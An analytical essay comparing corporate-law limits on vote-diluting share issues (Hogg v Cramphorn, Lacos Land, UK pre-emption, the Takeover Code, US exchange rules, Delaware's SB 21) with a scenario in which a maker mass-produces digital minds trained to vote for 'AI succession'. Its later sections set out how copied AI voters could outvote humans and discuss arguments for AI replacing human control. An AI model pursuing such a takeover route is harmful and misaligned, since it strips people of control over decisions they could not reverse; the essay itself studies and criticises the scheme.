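Shareholders' approval is also worthless if someone forced them to give it. In *Lacos Land Co. v. Arden Group, Inc.* (1986), another case Allen decided, Arden's shareholders had voted on 10 June for a new class of shares that would carry ten votes each and elect three-quarters of the board. Any shareholder could exchange ordinary shares for the new ones. But the new shares had weaker dividend rights and were hard to transfer, so almost nobody would want them except Bernard Briskin, the chief executive and a major shareholder.

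An exchange like this can shift control without adding any shares. If a company has 100 shares and only a holder of ten makes the exchange, that holder then has 100 of the 190 votes.

The plan won easily, with 64 per cent of the ordinary shares in favour and 14 per cent against. But Briskin had made it known that, without the plan, he would oppose transactions that might dilute him, even if the board considered them good for all the shareholders. Allen blocked the plan. An ordinary shareholder may vote selfishly, but a director has to support what is good for the company and cannot demand extra votes in return. Allen considered the threat improper even if Briskin sincerely believed that Arden would do better under his control. Shareholders who feared losing valuable deals had a reason to vote yes even if they thought the plan itself was bad, so the result did not show what they thought of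 it. The company had also sent them misleading information.

### Rules that require consent in advance

All these cases reached court after the board had acted, and most depended on what the directors were thinking. Some rules avoid that inquiry by requiring consent before the board issues shares, whatever its reasons.

#### Authority and pre-emption in the UK

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors generally need authority to issue shares, from the articles or a simple majority of the votes cast at a meeting. The authority must state a maximum amount and cannot last longer than five years. Directors of a private company with only one class of shares do not need it unless the articles provide otherwise.

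The Act also gives ordinary shareholders a pre-emptive right. A company that wants to sell ordinary shares for cash must first offer them to existing holders in proportion to their stakes, and keep the offer open for at least fourteen days. Shareholders can waive the right by 75 per cent of the votes cast, so anyone with more than a quarter of those votes can block a waiver. Listed companies ask for a limited waiver every year. Since 2022, guidelines from a body that represents investors and companies have supported waivers of up to 10 per cent of the shares for general purposes and another 10 per cent for acquisitions or specified investments.

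Pre-emption does not cover shares that a company issues in exchange for assets, as in the Lunkenheimer share swap, or for an employee scheme. It also helps only shareholders who can pay for the new shares. A board that knows its opponent is short of money can offer shares to everyone and expect the opponent's percentage stake to fall.

#### Rule 21 of the Takeover Code

The Takeover Panel, which supervises bids for British companies, enforces a code whose Rule 21 bars directors from issuing any shares, or doing anything else that could frustrate a bid, unless shareholders approve at a general meeting. The rule applies once a bid is under way or directors have reason to think a genuine one may be imminent. The Panel can make exceptions, for example where the company had already promised the shares. *Moran* is nearly the reverse, since it lets a Delaware board block the bidder first and defend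 its reasons later.

The rule does not apply to a shareholder who wants to replace the directors without making a bid, or to shares issued before a bid was in prospect. But the Code has another safeguard against large share issues to allies. Anyone who reaches 30 per cent of the votes must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. If new shares would take a friendly investor past that level, the Panel will usually waive this duty only after a vote of independent shareholders, excluding the investor. The Cramphorn trustees likewise had to stay out of the vote on their shares.

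#### The American exchanges

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares equal to 20 per cent or more of its existing shares or votes. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough. The exchanges exempt public offerings for cash, and private sales for cash at or above a minimum price based on recent trading. However, an issue that would transfer control of the company needs approval even at full price. If a company issues just under 20 per cent immediately and asks shareholders to approve the rest later, Nasdaq bars the first batch of shares from voting on the second.

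Separate voting-rights policies forbid listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes unequally, for example by issuing shares with extra votes or offering an exchange like Arden's. These policies apply even if shareholders approve the change, so no one has to ask whether they approved it freely. But companies can keep unequal share classes from before they listed, and the policies don't stop a board from selling ordinary one-vote shares to a friend.

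| Rule | Threshold | Who must consent | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK allotment authority | Any new shares | A majority of votes cast, up to five years ahead | Employee schemes; private companies with one class of shares |
| UK pre-emption | Any ordinary shares sold for cash | 75% of votes cast, to waive the right | Shares issued for assets; employee schemes |
| Takeover Code, Rule 21 | Any new shares once a bid is expected | A majority of votes cast | Earlier issues; contests without a bid |
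| US exchanges' 20% rules | 20% of existing shares or votes | A majority of votes cast | Smaller issues; public offerings; most cash sales at the minimum price |
| US voting-rights policies | Any unequal reduction in existing holders' votes | Consent does not help | New one-vote shares; classes that predate the listing |

None of these rules cancels shares automatically. Under the Companies Act, shares issued without authority are still valid, although directors who knowingly issue them commit an offence. Shareholders who were denied their pre-emptive rights can claim compensation. Breaching the Takeover Code does not void a transaction. An exchange can delist the company, but that mostly hurts the shareholders the rule was meant to protect. A diluted holder who wants the shares cancelled may therefore still have to prove an improper purpose.

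### Fixed rules or a test of purpose

Fixed rules are cheaper and easier to predict. Under a 20 per cent limit, the judge in the 29-day Millers trial could have compared the 4.5 million new shares with the 9 million existing ones and checked whether an exemption applied, without having to decide whether to believe the directors. An honest board also benefits because it can find out beforehand what it may do. Most importantly, a fixed rule works even against directors who hide their motives well, because applying it does not require discovering those motives.

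But a board can stay just below any threshold. Issuing eleven new shares would deprive a holder of 55 votes out of 100 of a majority. That is well under the American limit, so the directors could usually sell the shares to a friend without a shareholder vote. In Britain the same holder could refuse to waive pre-emption. But if shareholders had already waived it for 10 per cent of the shares before the holder bought in, the board could still issue ten, bringing the holder down to exactly half. Regulators could lower the limits, but companies would then need a vote for more of their ordinary fundraising, and they sometimes need money quickly. In April 2020, as the pandemic cut off companies' income, the British guidelines temporarily supported waivers of up to 20 per cent.

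The fixed rules are also weakened by their exemptions, several of which would cover Cramphorn's trust today. Both of the Companies Act's rules exempt employee schemes, and the Takeover Code now mainly covers companies whose shares trade, or recently traded, on a British market, which Cramphorn's did not. Polaroid's employee plan, at 14 per cent, was below the American limit. Only an inquiry into purpose can distinguish a plan that rewards employees from one that recruits them as voters. Courts can also use that inquiry to review a board's decision to move a meeting or reject a nomination, which no rule about share issues would cover.

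A consent requirement also protects only those with enough votes to refuse. A simple majority rule protects a majority holder, and a 75 per cent rule protects a holder of more than a quarter, as Tianrui once was. Someone with a tenth of the votes may get no protection from either. When the danger is a large holder, the rule can even help that holder. The coercive bidder in Allen's *Blasius* example could vote against the share issue that would bring everyone a better price.

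English law combines fixed rules with a test of purpose, which seems better than relying on either alone. Shareholders must consent to most share issues in advance, but directors who have that consent can still misuse it. The fixed rules deal with large and obvious dilution without an inquiry into motive, and courts examine motives only in the remaining cases. Some expensive trials still occur, but far fewer than if every disputed share issue depended on purpose alone.

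### Delaware's 2025 statute

Delaware has recently moved towards fixed rules, though for conflicts of interest rather than votes. Its governor signed Senate Bill 21, known as SB 21, on 25 March 2025. The law creates safe harbours, procedures that protect a transaction from challenge if a company follows them. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2025 Year in Review*, by a law firm that represented the governor in defending the statute, sets out three for a transaction in which a director has a personal interest:

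- disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the important facts;
- disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed, uncoerced vote;
- the transaction is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Any one of these safe harbours is enough. Transactions with controlling shareholders have similar safe harbours, but a controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the others needs approval from both a committee of disinterested directors and a shareholder vote, or must show that the deal is fair. On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected opponents' argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers.

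This could have reversed *Coster v. UIP*, since a sale at a fair price would be safe even if it caused someone to lose a vote. An exception in the statute, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026), prevents that. When a court considers an injunction, the safe harbours do not limit its review of devices "designed or intended to deter, delay, or preclude" a change of control or a change in the board's membership. Shareholders can also still seek equitable relief when an act breaks the company's charter or bylaws, as Empery's refusal of ATG's nominations did.

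SB 21 therefore does not replace the 2023 test when a shareholder seeks an injunction against interference with a vote. Its effect on other remedies is less certain. A safe harbour may bar a shareholder's claim for damages after an election that cannot usefully be repeated. Directors might also argue that cancelling shares already issued is not injunctive relief, though it would be odd if a board could escape review by issuing the shares quickly. Because the exception covers devices "designed or intended" to obstruct a change, courts may again have to determine a device's purpose before they know which rules apply.

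The safe harbours follow the principles of *Hogg* and *Lacos Land*. A shareholder with a material personal interest in a transaction does not count as disinterested, so someone who receives valuable new shares could not normally help approve the issue.

### Moving to Nevada or Texas

A company can also change the law that governs it by reincorporating in another state. Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after McCormick cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. Coinbase followed in 2025, and Dropbox moved to Nevada. Critics of Delaware have complained mainly about lawsuits over pay and deals with controlling shareholders, but moving changes the law for all of a company's internal disputes, including those over voting.

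Nevada has its own statutory test for directors who resist a change of control in a way that impedes shareholders' right to elect or remove directors. They must have had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and their action must be reasonable in relation to that threat. This resembles *Unocal*, but without Delaware's later requirement that the response go no further than necessary. The test does not apply to poison pills or to measures that affect only the timing of a vote, so a board that brought its annual meeting forward, as Chris-Craft's did, would start with the ordinary presumption in its favour.

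Outcomes in Texas are harder to predict. Since 2025, a shareholder who sues a director of a listed Texas company must rebut a statutory presumption of good faith and then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. An honest board that blocked a vote, as Atlas's did, might never be personally liable under that standard. It is less clear how far the statute would limit a judge's power to cancel shares or restore a seat.

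Shareholders normally have to approve a move out of Delaware, and Delaware courts will usually respect their decision if nobody is fighting for control. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada because the board had adopted it on a "clear day". But exchange rules depend on where a company lists its shares, so a company that leaves Delaware and stays on Nasdaq still needs shareholder approval before it sells a large block of new shares privately at a discount.

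## The problem of votes for mass-produced digital minds

A board can create new votes in an afternoon by issuing shares. Adding voters to a public electorate usually takes years, because people have to grow up or immigrate before they can vote. If digital minds could vote, their maker could produce a large bloc of them shortly before a decision.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society "must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". Bostrom and Shulman, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered this very tentatively, in a long list of propositions they were not yet ready to endorse.

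Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had already raised the choice in *Robot rights rule* (2015). If a sentient machine could copy itself and its copies wanted a say in government, he asked, would we take away its right to copy itself or its right to participate? In The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), he gave the example of an AI that makes 10 million versions of itself every second.

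### Why the voters could be cheap and predictable

Shulman and Bostrom's earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), explains how quickly such a population could grow. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Growth that takes humans centuries could therefore happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copy of a mature mind is also mature from the start, without a nine-month pregnancy or a childhood. Each digital mind would probably cost much less to support than a person, since it needs no food and no physical home beyond a share of a computer.

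A copy also begins with the original's goals. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying works best for goals that do not depend on who holds them. Copies of a mind that wants to be rich may compete, because each will want its own fortune, but copies of a mind that wants AI systems to govern all want the same thing. The maker can also observe some copies to predict how the others will behave. Directors never had this much assurance about friendly shareholders such as Polaroid's employees or Peter Bonnell.

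Copies might still diverge as they had different experiences, so their maker could probably rely on them more the day after copying than ten years later.

### How many new voters it takes

Suppose that N people can vote on AI succession and that a fraction s of them supports it. The maker adds m digital minds, all of them supporters. If everyone votes and nobody changes sides, the proposal receives sN + m votes out of N + m. By the same formula as in *Hogg v Cramphorn*, with the sN existing supporters in place of the directors' d votes, it has a simple majority when

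m > N(1 − 2s).

If the proposal needs two thirds of the votes, the condition becomes

m ≥ N(2 − 3s).

If there are a million existing voters and 30 per cent support the proposal, the maker needs just over 400,000 new minds for a simple majority and 1,100,000 for two thirds. In the second case, the proposal would win 1.4 million votes out of 2.1 million. The 700,000 opponents would all still vote against it, but voting dilution would have cut their share of the vote from 70 per cent to a third.

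Requiring a two-thirds majority therefore makes the maker pay for 2.75 times as many minds, which may only delay the result. If the cost of making and running a mind halved twice, the larger bloc would cost less than the smaller one did originally.

The maker has a harder task if some of the new minds vote the other way. Let r be the fraction that votes as the maker expects, and q the share of the vote that the proposal needs. The number required is then N(q − s)/(r − q), as long as r is greater than q. For the same million voters:

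| Share of the vote needed | New minds, if all support the proposal | New minds, if 90% support it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Just over 400,000 | Just over 500,000 |
| Two thirds | 1,100,000 | About 1,571,000 |
| Three quarters | 1,800,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 90 per cent | 6,000,000 | No number is enough |

A higher threshold can therefore stop the maker only if enough of the new minds dissent. If they are all perfectly loyal, any threshold short of unanimity only increases the number the maker has to create. A unanimity rule would let a single voter block any proposal.

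A minimum voting age would slow the maker down. Stone, in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is old enough to hold the office and its copies are old enough to vote. The AI has to plan that far ahead, and somebody has to pay for the computing in the meantime. But the law would have to count calendar years rather than years of experience. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would have eighteen years of experience in less than a week.

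### Equal status, unequal votes

The obvious way to stop the maker is to give the new minds no vote, or less than a full one. This is harder to justify if, as Bostrom and Shulman propose, a mind's origin does not affect its moral status, meaning whether and how much it matters for its own sake. On their view, a copy that someone made overnight matters as much as a mind that took thirty years to develop, if the two function alike, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. Yet they also say that the law might limit the political power of copies that someone had illegally mass-produced, even if similar minds with a different origin kept theirs.

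They reconcile these claims by arguing that equal status does not always require equal treatment. Doctors might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she will benefit more, without thinking an older patient matters less. Limiting the copies' political power would also discourage people from making such copies and reduce the damage if someone made them anyway.

This is consistent, but the copies would be penalised for someone else's choice. American states used to give children born outside marriage fewer legal rights, partly to discourage such births. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that penalising the child was an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parents. Limiting the copies' votes would probably deter better, because the maker would have little reason to create them without the votes. But it would still be unfair to the copies, who would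 have to obey laws they had no say in.

The exception also covers only illegal copies, so society would have to regulate creation before this argument could apply. If a maker produced a million voters where no law forbade it, the argument would give no reason to limit their votes.

People who doubt that digital minds are conscious can avoid the conflict. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* examines a companion principle, that the material a mind runs on should not affect its status either. This principle applies only between beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks consciousness requires biological neurons can accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

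Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, do not think the question should depend on consciousness. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything, although they do not believe current systems have them. Such a system would be a person with its own claims, but these might differ from a human's because it might survive under different conditions and have different reasons to cooperate. They therefore call for a new political philosophy rather than simply extending human rights to artificial persons.

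Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that a system that runs for only a few minutes could be a person, even if it were conscious, because a person exercises Rawls's two capacities over a whole life. Their account may therefore exclude the crudest kind of bloc voter, since a million minds switched on for polling day and deleted that evening might not include any persons.

### Sharing votes, licensing creation or withholding the vote

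Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing each rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. For instance, the creator might have to share one vote with the copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. The group would have one vote however large it grew, so copying would bring no political gain.

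This works less well when the maker is a company, which normally has no vote to share. A maker could also design a million slightly different minds with the same opinion about succession, and a court would have to decide which counted as copies. Sharing a vote could also be unfair, since two copies that had spent twenty years in different jobs and cities might disagree about nearly everything but would still have half a vote each.

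Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, rejects the idea that an AI would be less of a person because someone could duplicate it. He thinks persons normally deserve the vote, to the extent that it suits their situation and capacities. He also thinks people who create a humanlike AI owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that every copy is a separate person, since an exact copy might be another instance of the original. It therefore seems most reasonable for copies to share one vote right after copying, and less so as their lives diverge.

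The alternative is to limit creation and give every mind that exists a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think governments would ration permits or make prospective parents post a bond large enough to support the child. Similar rules for digital minds would avoid creating second-class citizens. But a bond would not stop a maker rich enough to support every mind it created, so a quota would protect elections better.

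Licensing also has problems. Stone argues that if AIs were legal persons in the United States, laws limiting their reproduction would be unconstitutional. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers, because people could create minds there in secret. Licensing would also give the government influence over the electorate. If the government gave licences mainly to makers whose minds would support it, it would be acting much like a board that chooses who receives new shares.

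Another possibility is to give digital minds legal protection but no vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. It does not recommend as many rights as possible, because some would give digital people more legitimate power and so make a takeover easier. That concern plainly applies to the vote. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes that online voting systems give one vote to each natural person and none to any non-human digital entity. This is meant to stop an attacker from voting many times through fake identities and bots. Excluding bots wrongs nobody, because they have no interests to represent, but conscious digital minds might have interests much like ours.

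*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates what exclusion would mean for such a mind with Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She has to follow society's rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord. The company that made her does not let her develop or express political views, in case they anger its customers. Emma seems to have the same kind of stake in political decisions as anyone else who lives under them.

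People may not know whether Emma really has these interests. Schwitzgebel calls this a catastrophic dilemma. Treating AIs as persons could mean sacrificing real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, but refusing to do so could terribly wrong actual persons. Mass production makes either mistake worse, because it would apply to every copy.

Digital minds may not get broad rights soon even if they exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast of about fifty experts was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, and 30 per cent would want them to have civil rights beyond that. If the forecast is right, a maker of digital minds would first have to persuade the existing electorate to let them vote. Extending the vote further might be easier, because the first digital voters could help to admit more.

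### Who argues for AI succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that AI succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if artificial beings could have much better lives than ours, we have strong moral grounds to let them replace us, provided people now alive would sacrifice fairly little.

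Shulman and Bostrom show how far the second kind of argument can go. Digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would then give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and they suggest that in an enormously richer world, humans might do at least 90 per cent as well as if they had kept everything. *Questions about and Objections* criticises them for not explaining how they reached the 90 per cent. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman want superintelligent digital minds to play a major role in shaping the future, but suggest that existing humanity could control, for example, a tenth of all accessible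 resources.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes creating beings with greater moral status, power and capacity for well-being than ours. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argues that such beings would have the strongest claim to scarce resources and humans would be obliged to give way to them, so humans have a reason not to create them. Others argue that we have a duty to existing people that does not extend to creating new ones, however happy the new ones would be.

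Supporters of AI succession argue that it is inevitable or that it would lead to valuable lives, and opponents point to what humans would lose. None of these arguments relies on the consent of digital minds, so a vote won by creating such minds would make succession look democratically approved without strengthening either side's case.

Shulman and Bostrom come closest to appealing to such consent, but they do so to protect humans. To keep digital minds from taking everything, they suggest creating a supermajority of happy ones that want to preserve human rights and property. They think the arrangement would be easier to defend if those minds endorsed it. A supporter of succession might use the same method for the opposite aim.

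They acknowledge that it may be wrong to design minds to agree, just as many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular values. They see two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. A well-designed mind might also have no hidden wishes that conflict with the ones its maker chose. But in the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests. If so, designed agreement is weak support for either protecting humans or replacing them.

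### The law in late 2026

No country appears to let AI systems vote in public elections. The best-known grant of legal status to one was largely symbolic. Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* recounts that on 25 October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. Saudi Arabia does not elect its national government, so even human citizens cannot vote in national elections there.

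Some American states have denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient as well. Most places have no such statute, but their laws assume that voters are human. The US Constitution, for instance, protects the votes of citizens who are at least eighteen, and makes people citizens by birth or naturalisation. Calo told The Boston Globe that assumptions about physical, biological people run throughout the Constitution.

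Legal personhood alone would not give an AI the vote. Companies are legal persons almost everywhere, but they can rarely vote in public elections. A few towns in Delaware let companies vote if they own local property. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, one property manager cast 31 votes through the companies he controlled, and the city later changed its rules.

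## Applying the corporate tests to a maker of digital voters

No court has ever ruled on a maker of digital voters, so the tests for directors can apply to one only by analogy. Suppose that digital minds are real moral subjects and that the law gives each of them a vote from the day it starts running. A million people can already vote on AI succession, and 30 per cent of them support it. Everyone votes, and a simple majority decides. Four cases raise different problems:

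- **Case A.** A few weeks before the vote, a maker creates 500,000 minds and trains them to favour succession.
- **Case B.** Over several years, a maker creates 600,000 minds to do useful work. It does not train them to hold any view on succession, but 85 per cent of them come to support it.
- **Case C.** Years ago, a maker stored 500,000 early minds and promised to restart them once it could afford to. It keeps the promise just before the vote. The minds are free to vote either way.
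- **Case D.** The existing voters ban new minds, or deny them the vote, so that succession can never pass.

| Case | Votes for succession | Total votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | Passes with 53.3% |
| B | 810,000 | 1,600,000 | Passes with 50.6% |
| C | 300,000, plus any from the restarted minds | 1,500,000 | Passes if more than 90% of the restarted minds support it |
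| D | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | Fails with 30% |

### Whether a maker owes the voters anything

Directors have to justify interfering with a vote because they are fiduciaries, but nobody has entrusted a private maker of digital minds with anything. It may just own computers and know how to create them, in a country where the law gives each mind a vote.

The analogy is closest if the maker is a government. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) argues that a state acts legitimately only if people can understand its actions as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. A government that manufactured half a million supporters to outvote 70 per cent of its citizens could hardly claim to be acting on their behalf. *Politicians as Fiduciaries* (Rave, 2013) applies corporate law to elections. American legislators often draw their own districts, so they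 can choose their voters, much as directors do when they issue shares to friends. Rave wants courts to examine district maps strictly unless a neutral body, such as an independent commission, has drawn them.

These theories are harder to apply to a private maker. *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) extends the state's duty to "statelike actors" and traces it to taking on irresistible power over other people. A maker may have such power over the minds it creates, because it can copy them, alter them or switch them off. If so, it would have a duty not to treat them as mere instruments, and creating them to win a vote comes close to that. But it has no such power over the million existing voters, at least until succession passes.

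A better reply is that the maker's power needs supervision even if the maker is not a fiduciary. An outsider who buys shares to win a vote generally owes the other shareholders no fiduciary duty, but buys only votes that already exist. Only the board can increase the total, and courts watch that power closely because it lets directors choose the electorate. The maker has the same power, although it comes from technology rather than the voters. Election law also restrains people who owe voters no fiduciary duty. In most democracies, a private citizen who bribes voters or registers fake ones commits an offence. Legislators could write something like the corporate test into election law, and the officials who register voters could apply it.

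Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), warns against applying private fiduciary law to politics too readily. A trustee or agent usually serves identifiable people whose interests a judge can work out, but the public has many conflicting interests, and judges who enforce loyalty to it may impose their own politics. In one of her examples, a legislator redraws districts to correct racial gerrymandering, and a court strikes down the map because the legislator might also benefit from it. Jackson still considers corporate law the best private model for public office, because its judges mostly leave policy to directors and intervene to protect the vote. A judge who followed that division could decide whether a maker may add voters without deciding whether AI succession is a good idea.

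### Whether a vote was pending

The makers in Cases A and C acted just before a vote. Case B is less clear because its maker produced minds over several years, perhaps starting before anyone had proposed a vote on succession.

A contest for control of a company usually has a fairly definite beginning, but people may argue about AI succession for decades. Makers could claim throughout that no vote was in sight. Opponents could reply that one always was, and if they were right, every maker would have to justify its ordinary production at all times as if it were interfering with an election.

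A formal event, such as introducing a bill or filing a referendum petition, would provide a definite date. But a maker who knew a petition was coming could hurry to finish its minds first. Delaware judges deal with this by considering what directors knew. Ionic's directors had known for months that a shareholder was gathering support, so they could not rely on having acted before any formal nomination. Similarly, a court could ask whether the maker, when it decided to create the minds, knew of an organised effort to hold a vote.

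This might divide Case B in two. Suppose the maker had planned only 400,000 minds when the campaign for a vote began, and then decided to add 200,000. If 85 per cent of the original 400,000 supported succession, the proposal would have received 640,000 votes out of 1.4 million, or 45.7 per cent, and failed. The 200,000 added minds changed the result, so the maker would have to explain why it needed them then. If it had settled on all 600,000 long before the campaign, it would have acted on a clear day.

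### Why the maker created the minds

The maker in Case A may sincerely believe succession would be best for everyone, including people who oppose it. Its sincerity is no more a defense than the Atlas directors' was, because it created the minds to defeat the existing majority.

A court might find it easier to establish the maker's purpose than that of directors. To train half a million minds to favour succession, the maker has to specify what the training rewards, and its records may show this. The maker might object that inspectors would see its trade secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It could have full access to a private computer, report whether anything illegal was happening there, and then discard its memories of everything else.

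Case B passes the usual tests of purpose. The maker mainly wanted workers, and it would have created the same minds at the same time even if nobody had been planning a vote, which satisfies the "but for" test. Yet the opponents of succession still lose, as they do in Case A. They start with 70 per cent of the vote and finish with 790,000 of 1.6 million votes, or 49.4 per cent, even though 90,000 of the new minds join them.

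Births, deaths and immigration change every electorate, and parents do not wrong their neighbours by raising children who vote differently, so one response is that creating digital voters wrongs nobody either. But human populations change slowly enough for voters to respond. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if nobody regulates how digital minds multiply, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run may override the values of existing electorates. That could happen without anyone intending it, in which case nobody would fail a test of purpose.

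Scholars of fiduciary law disagree about how much motives should matter. Criddle and Fox-Decent read Leib and Galoob's *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016) as saying that fiduciaries must give weight to their beneficiaries' interests for the beneficiaries' own sake, and can breach that duty by deliberating badly, whatever they go on to do. If a maker owed voters a duty of this kind, Case A would be a much clearer breach than Case B. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that much of public law is about whether an official can publicly justify a decision, and that the official's personal motives are irrelevant.

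Their approach is more useful for Case B because a government could have to justify admitting 600,000 new voters to the electorate even if their maker had no political aim. But it also makes the judge's task harder. A judge can ask a maker why it needed workers and check the answer against its accounts, but whether an electorate should grow by 60 per cent in a few years is a political question, and Jackson's warning about judges fully applies to it.

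#### Designed and predicted votes

Polaroid's board could predict that its employees would probably oppose a takeover, but it could not control their opinions. A maker of digital minds can choose a design because of how the minds will probably vote, or train them to hold a particular view.

Suppose the maker in Case B had two designs, equally cheap and equally good at the work, and predicted that 85 per cent of minds with the first design would support succession but only 60 per cent with the second. With the second design, succession would have received 660,000 votes out of 1.6 million, or 41.3 per cent. If the maker chose the first design to win the vote, its need for workers explains the number of minds it created but not their design. A judge can therefore apply the "but for" test to the design as well as to the number and date, just as they would ask why a company that needed money sold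 its shares to a particular buyer. If the first design had been cheaper and the maker would have chosen it regardless of the vote, the maker would pass the test.

Training a mind to support succession, as in Case A, involves a further kind of control. Shulman and Bostrom explain that one objection to engineering children's values is that it bypasses the child's own mind and will by acting before birth. The same objection applies to Case A. Unlike someone who sells their vote or gives it up under a threat, these minds may never have had another opinion they might have voted for.

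Nobody pressured these minds, and they really do want what they are voting for, so Case A does not quite meet the corporate definition of coercion. But courts disregard coerced votes, such as the one in *Lacos Land*, partly because those votes do not show what the voters think of a proposal on its merits. That reason also applies to Case A, where half a million votes mostly show what one maker thinks.

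The maker's best answer is that every mind gets its first values from somewhere, and that human parents pass on their religion and politics too. Bostrom and Shulman accept that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be. That answer is a good defence of training a mind to be curious or kind, but a poor one of giving it an opinion on a referendum a few weeks away, because a mind can function well without such an opinion. The maker could have left succession out of the training and let the minds hear both sides. They would not have been perfectly neutral, but the maker would not have decided the question for them.

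A court could test how far the maker had fixed the minds' opinions by presenting the strongest case against succession to a thousand of them and counting how many changed their view. If none did, whatever the evidence, their training had probably left them little room to judge for themselves. But the court should use this result only as evidence against the maker, not as a reason to deny the minds a vote. Many people never change their political opinions either, and no democracy makes the right to vote depend on being open to persuasion.

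### What threat could justify adding voters

The maker in Case A could say the threat is that people are about to reject the best future available to them. This argument is another version of "we know better", and it fails even if the maker is right about succession. The maker was free to spend its money persuading the million existing voters.

The maker would do better to argue that the opportunity will disappear, as the Inter-Tel directors did in *Mercier*. Suppose the maker has good evidence that a hostile government will seize control of all advanced AI unless people approve succession this year. This would be a real threat. But at Inter-Tel, the fear of losing an offer justified only delaying the vote briefly, and the shareholders still decided. It would not have justified issuing enough shares to approve the sale without them.

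#### A vote that nobody can reverse

AI succession might also be permanent, whereas company law usually assumes that voters can correct their mistakes. Jackson points out that dissatisfied shareholders can also sell their shares, and dissatisfied citizens can leave the country. After succession, people might have no effective vote and no way to leave.

Some company votes are also final, such as a vote for a merger that ends the company's independent existence. But its shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer and can invest elsewhere. Humanity would have no such alternative if it gave up control over the future.

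This difference makes Case A worse. Voters can usually vote again if they reject succession by mistake, but they may not get another chance if they approve it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific, permanent choices early, particularly ones that might remove the will to reverse them. If minds trained to support succession take control, only they will have enough power to reverse the decision, and they will have been designed not to want to.

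A supporter can reply that waiting is also irreversible, because lives that could have been very good would be lost. How much this matters depends partly on ethics. On the total view in population ethics, a world is better the more well-being it contains. Bostrom and Shulman note that this view gives a good life the same weight whenever it occurs. A delay of a few years would then matter little if most of those lives could still come later, but a great deal if they could not. The maker would therefore still need evidence that the chance for those lives was about to disappear.

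#### A promise to stored minds

The maker in Case C has a better reason than the maker in Case A. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving advanced AI systems in storage so that people can later revive them and improve their lives. They also think some early systems may deserve compensation for restrictions placed on them for public safety. A maker that had promised to restart such minds would have an obligation to them unrelated to succession.

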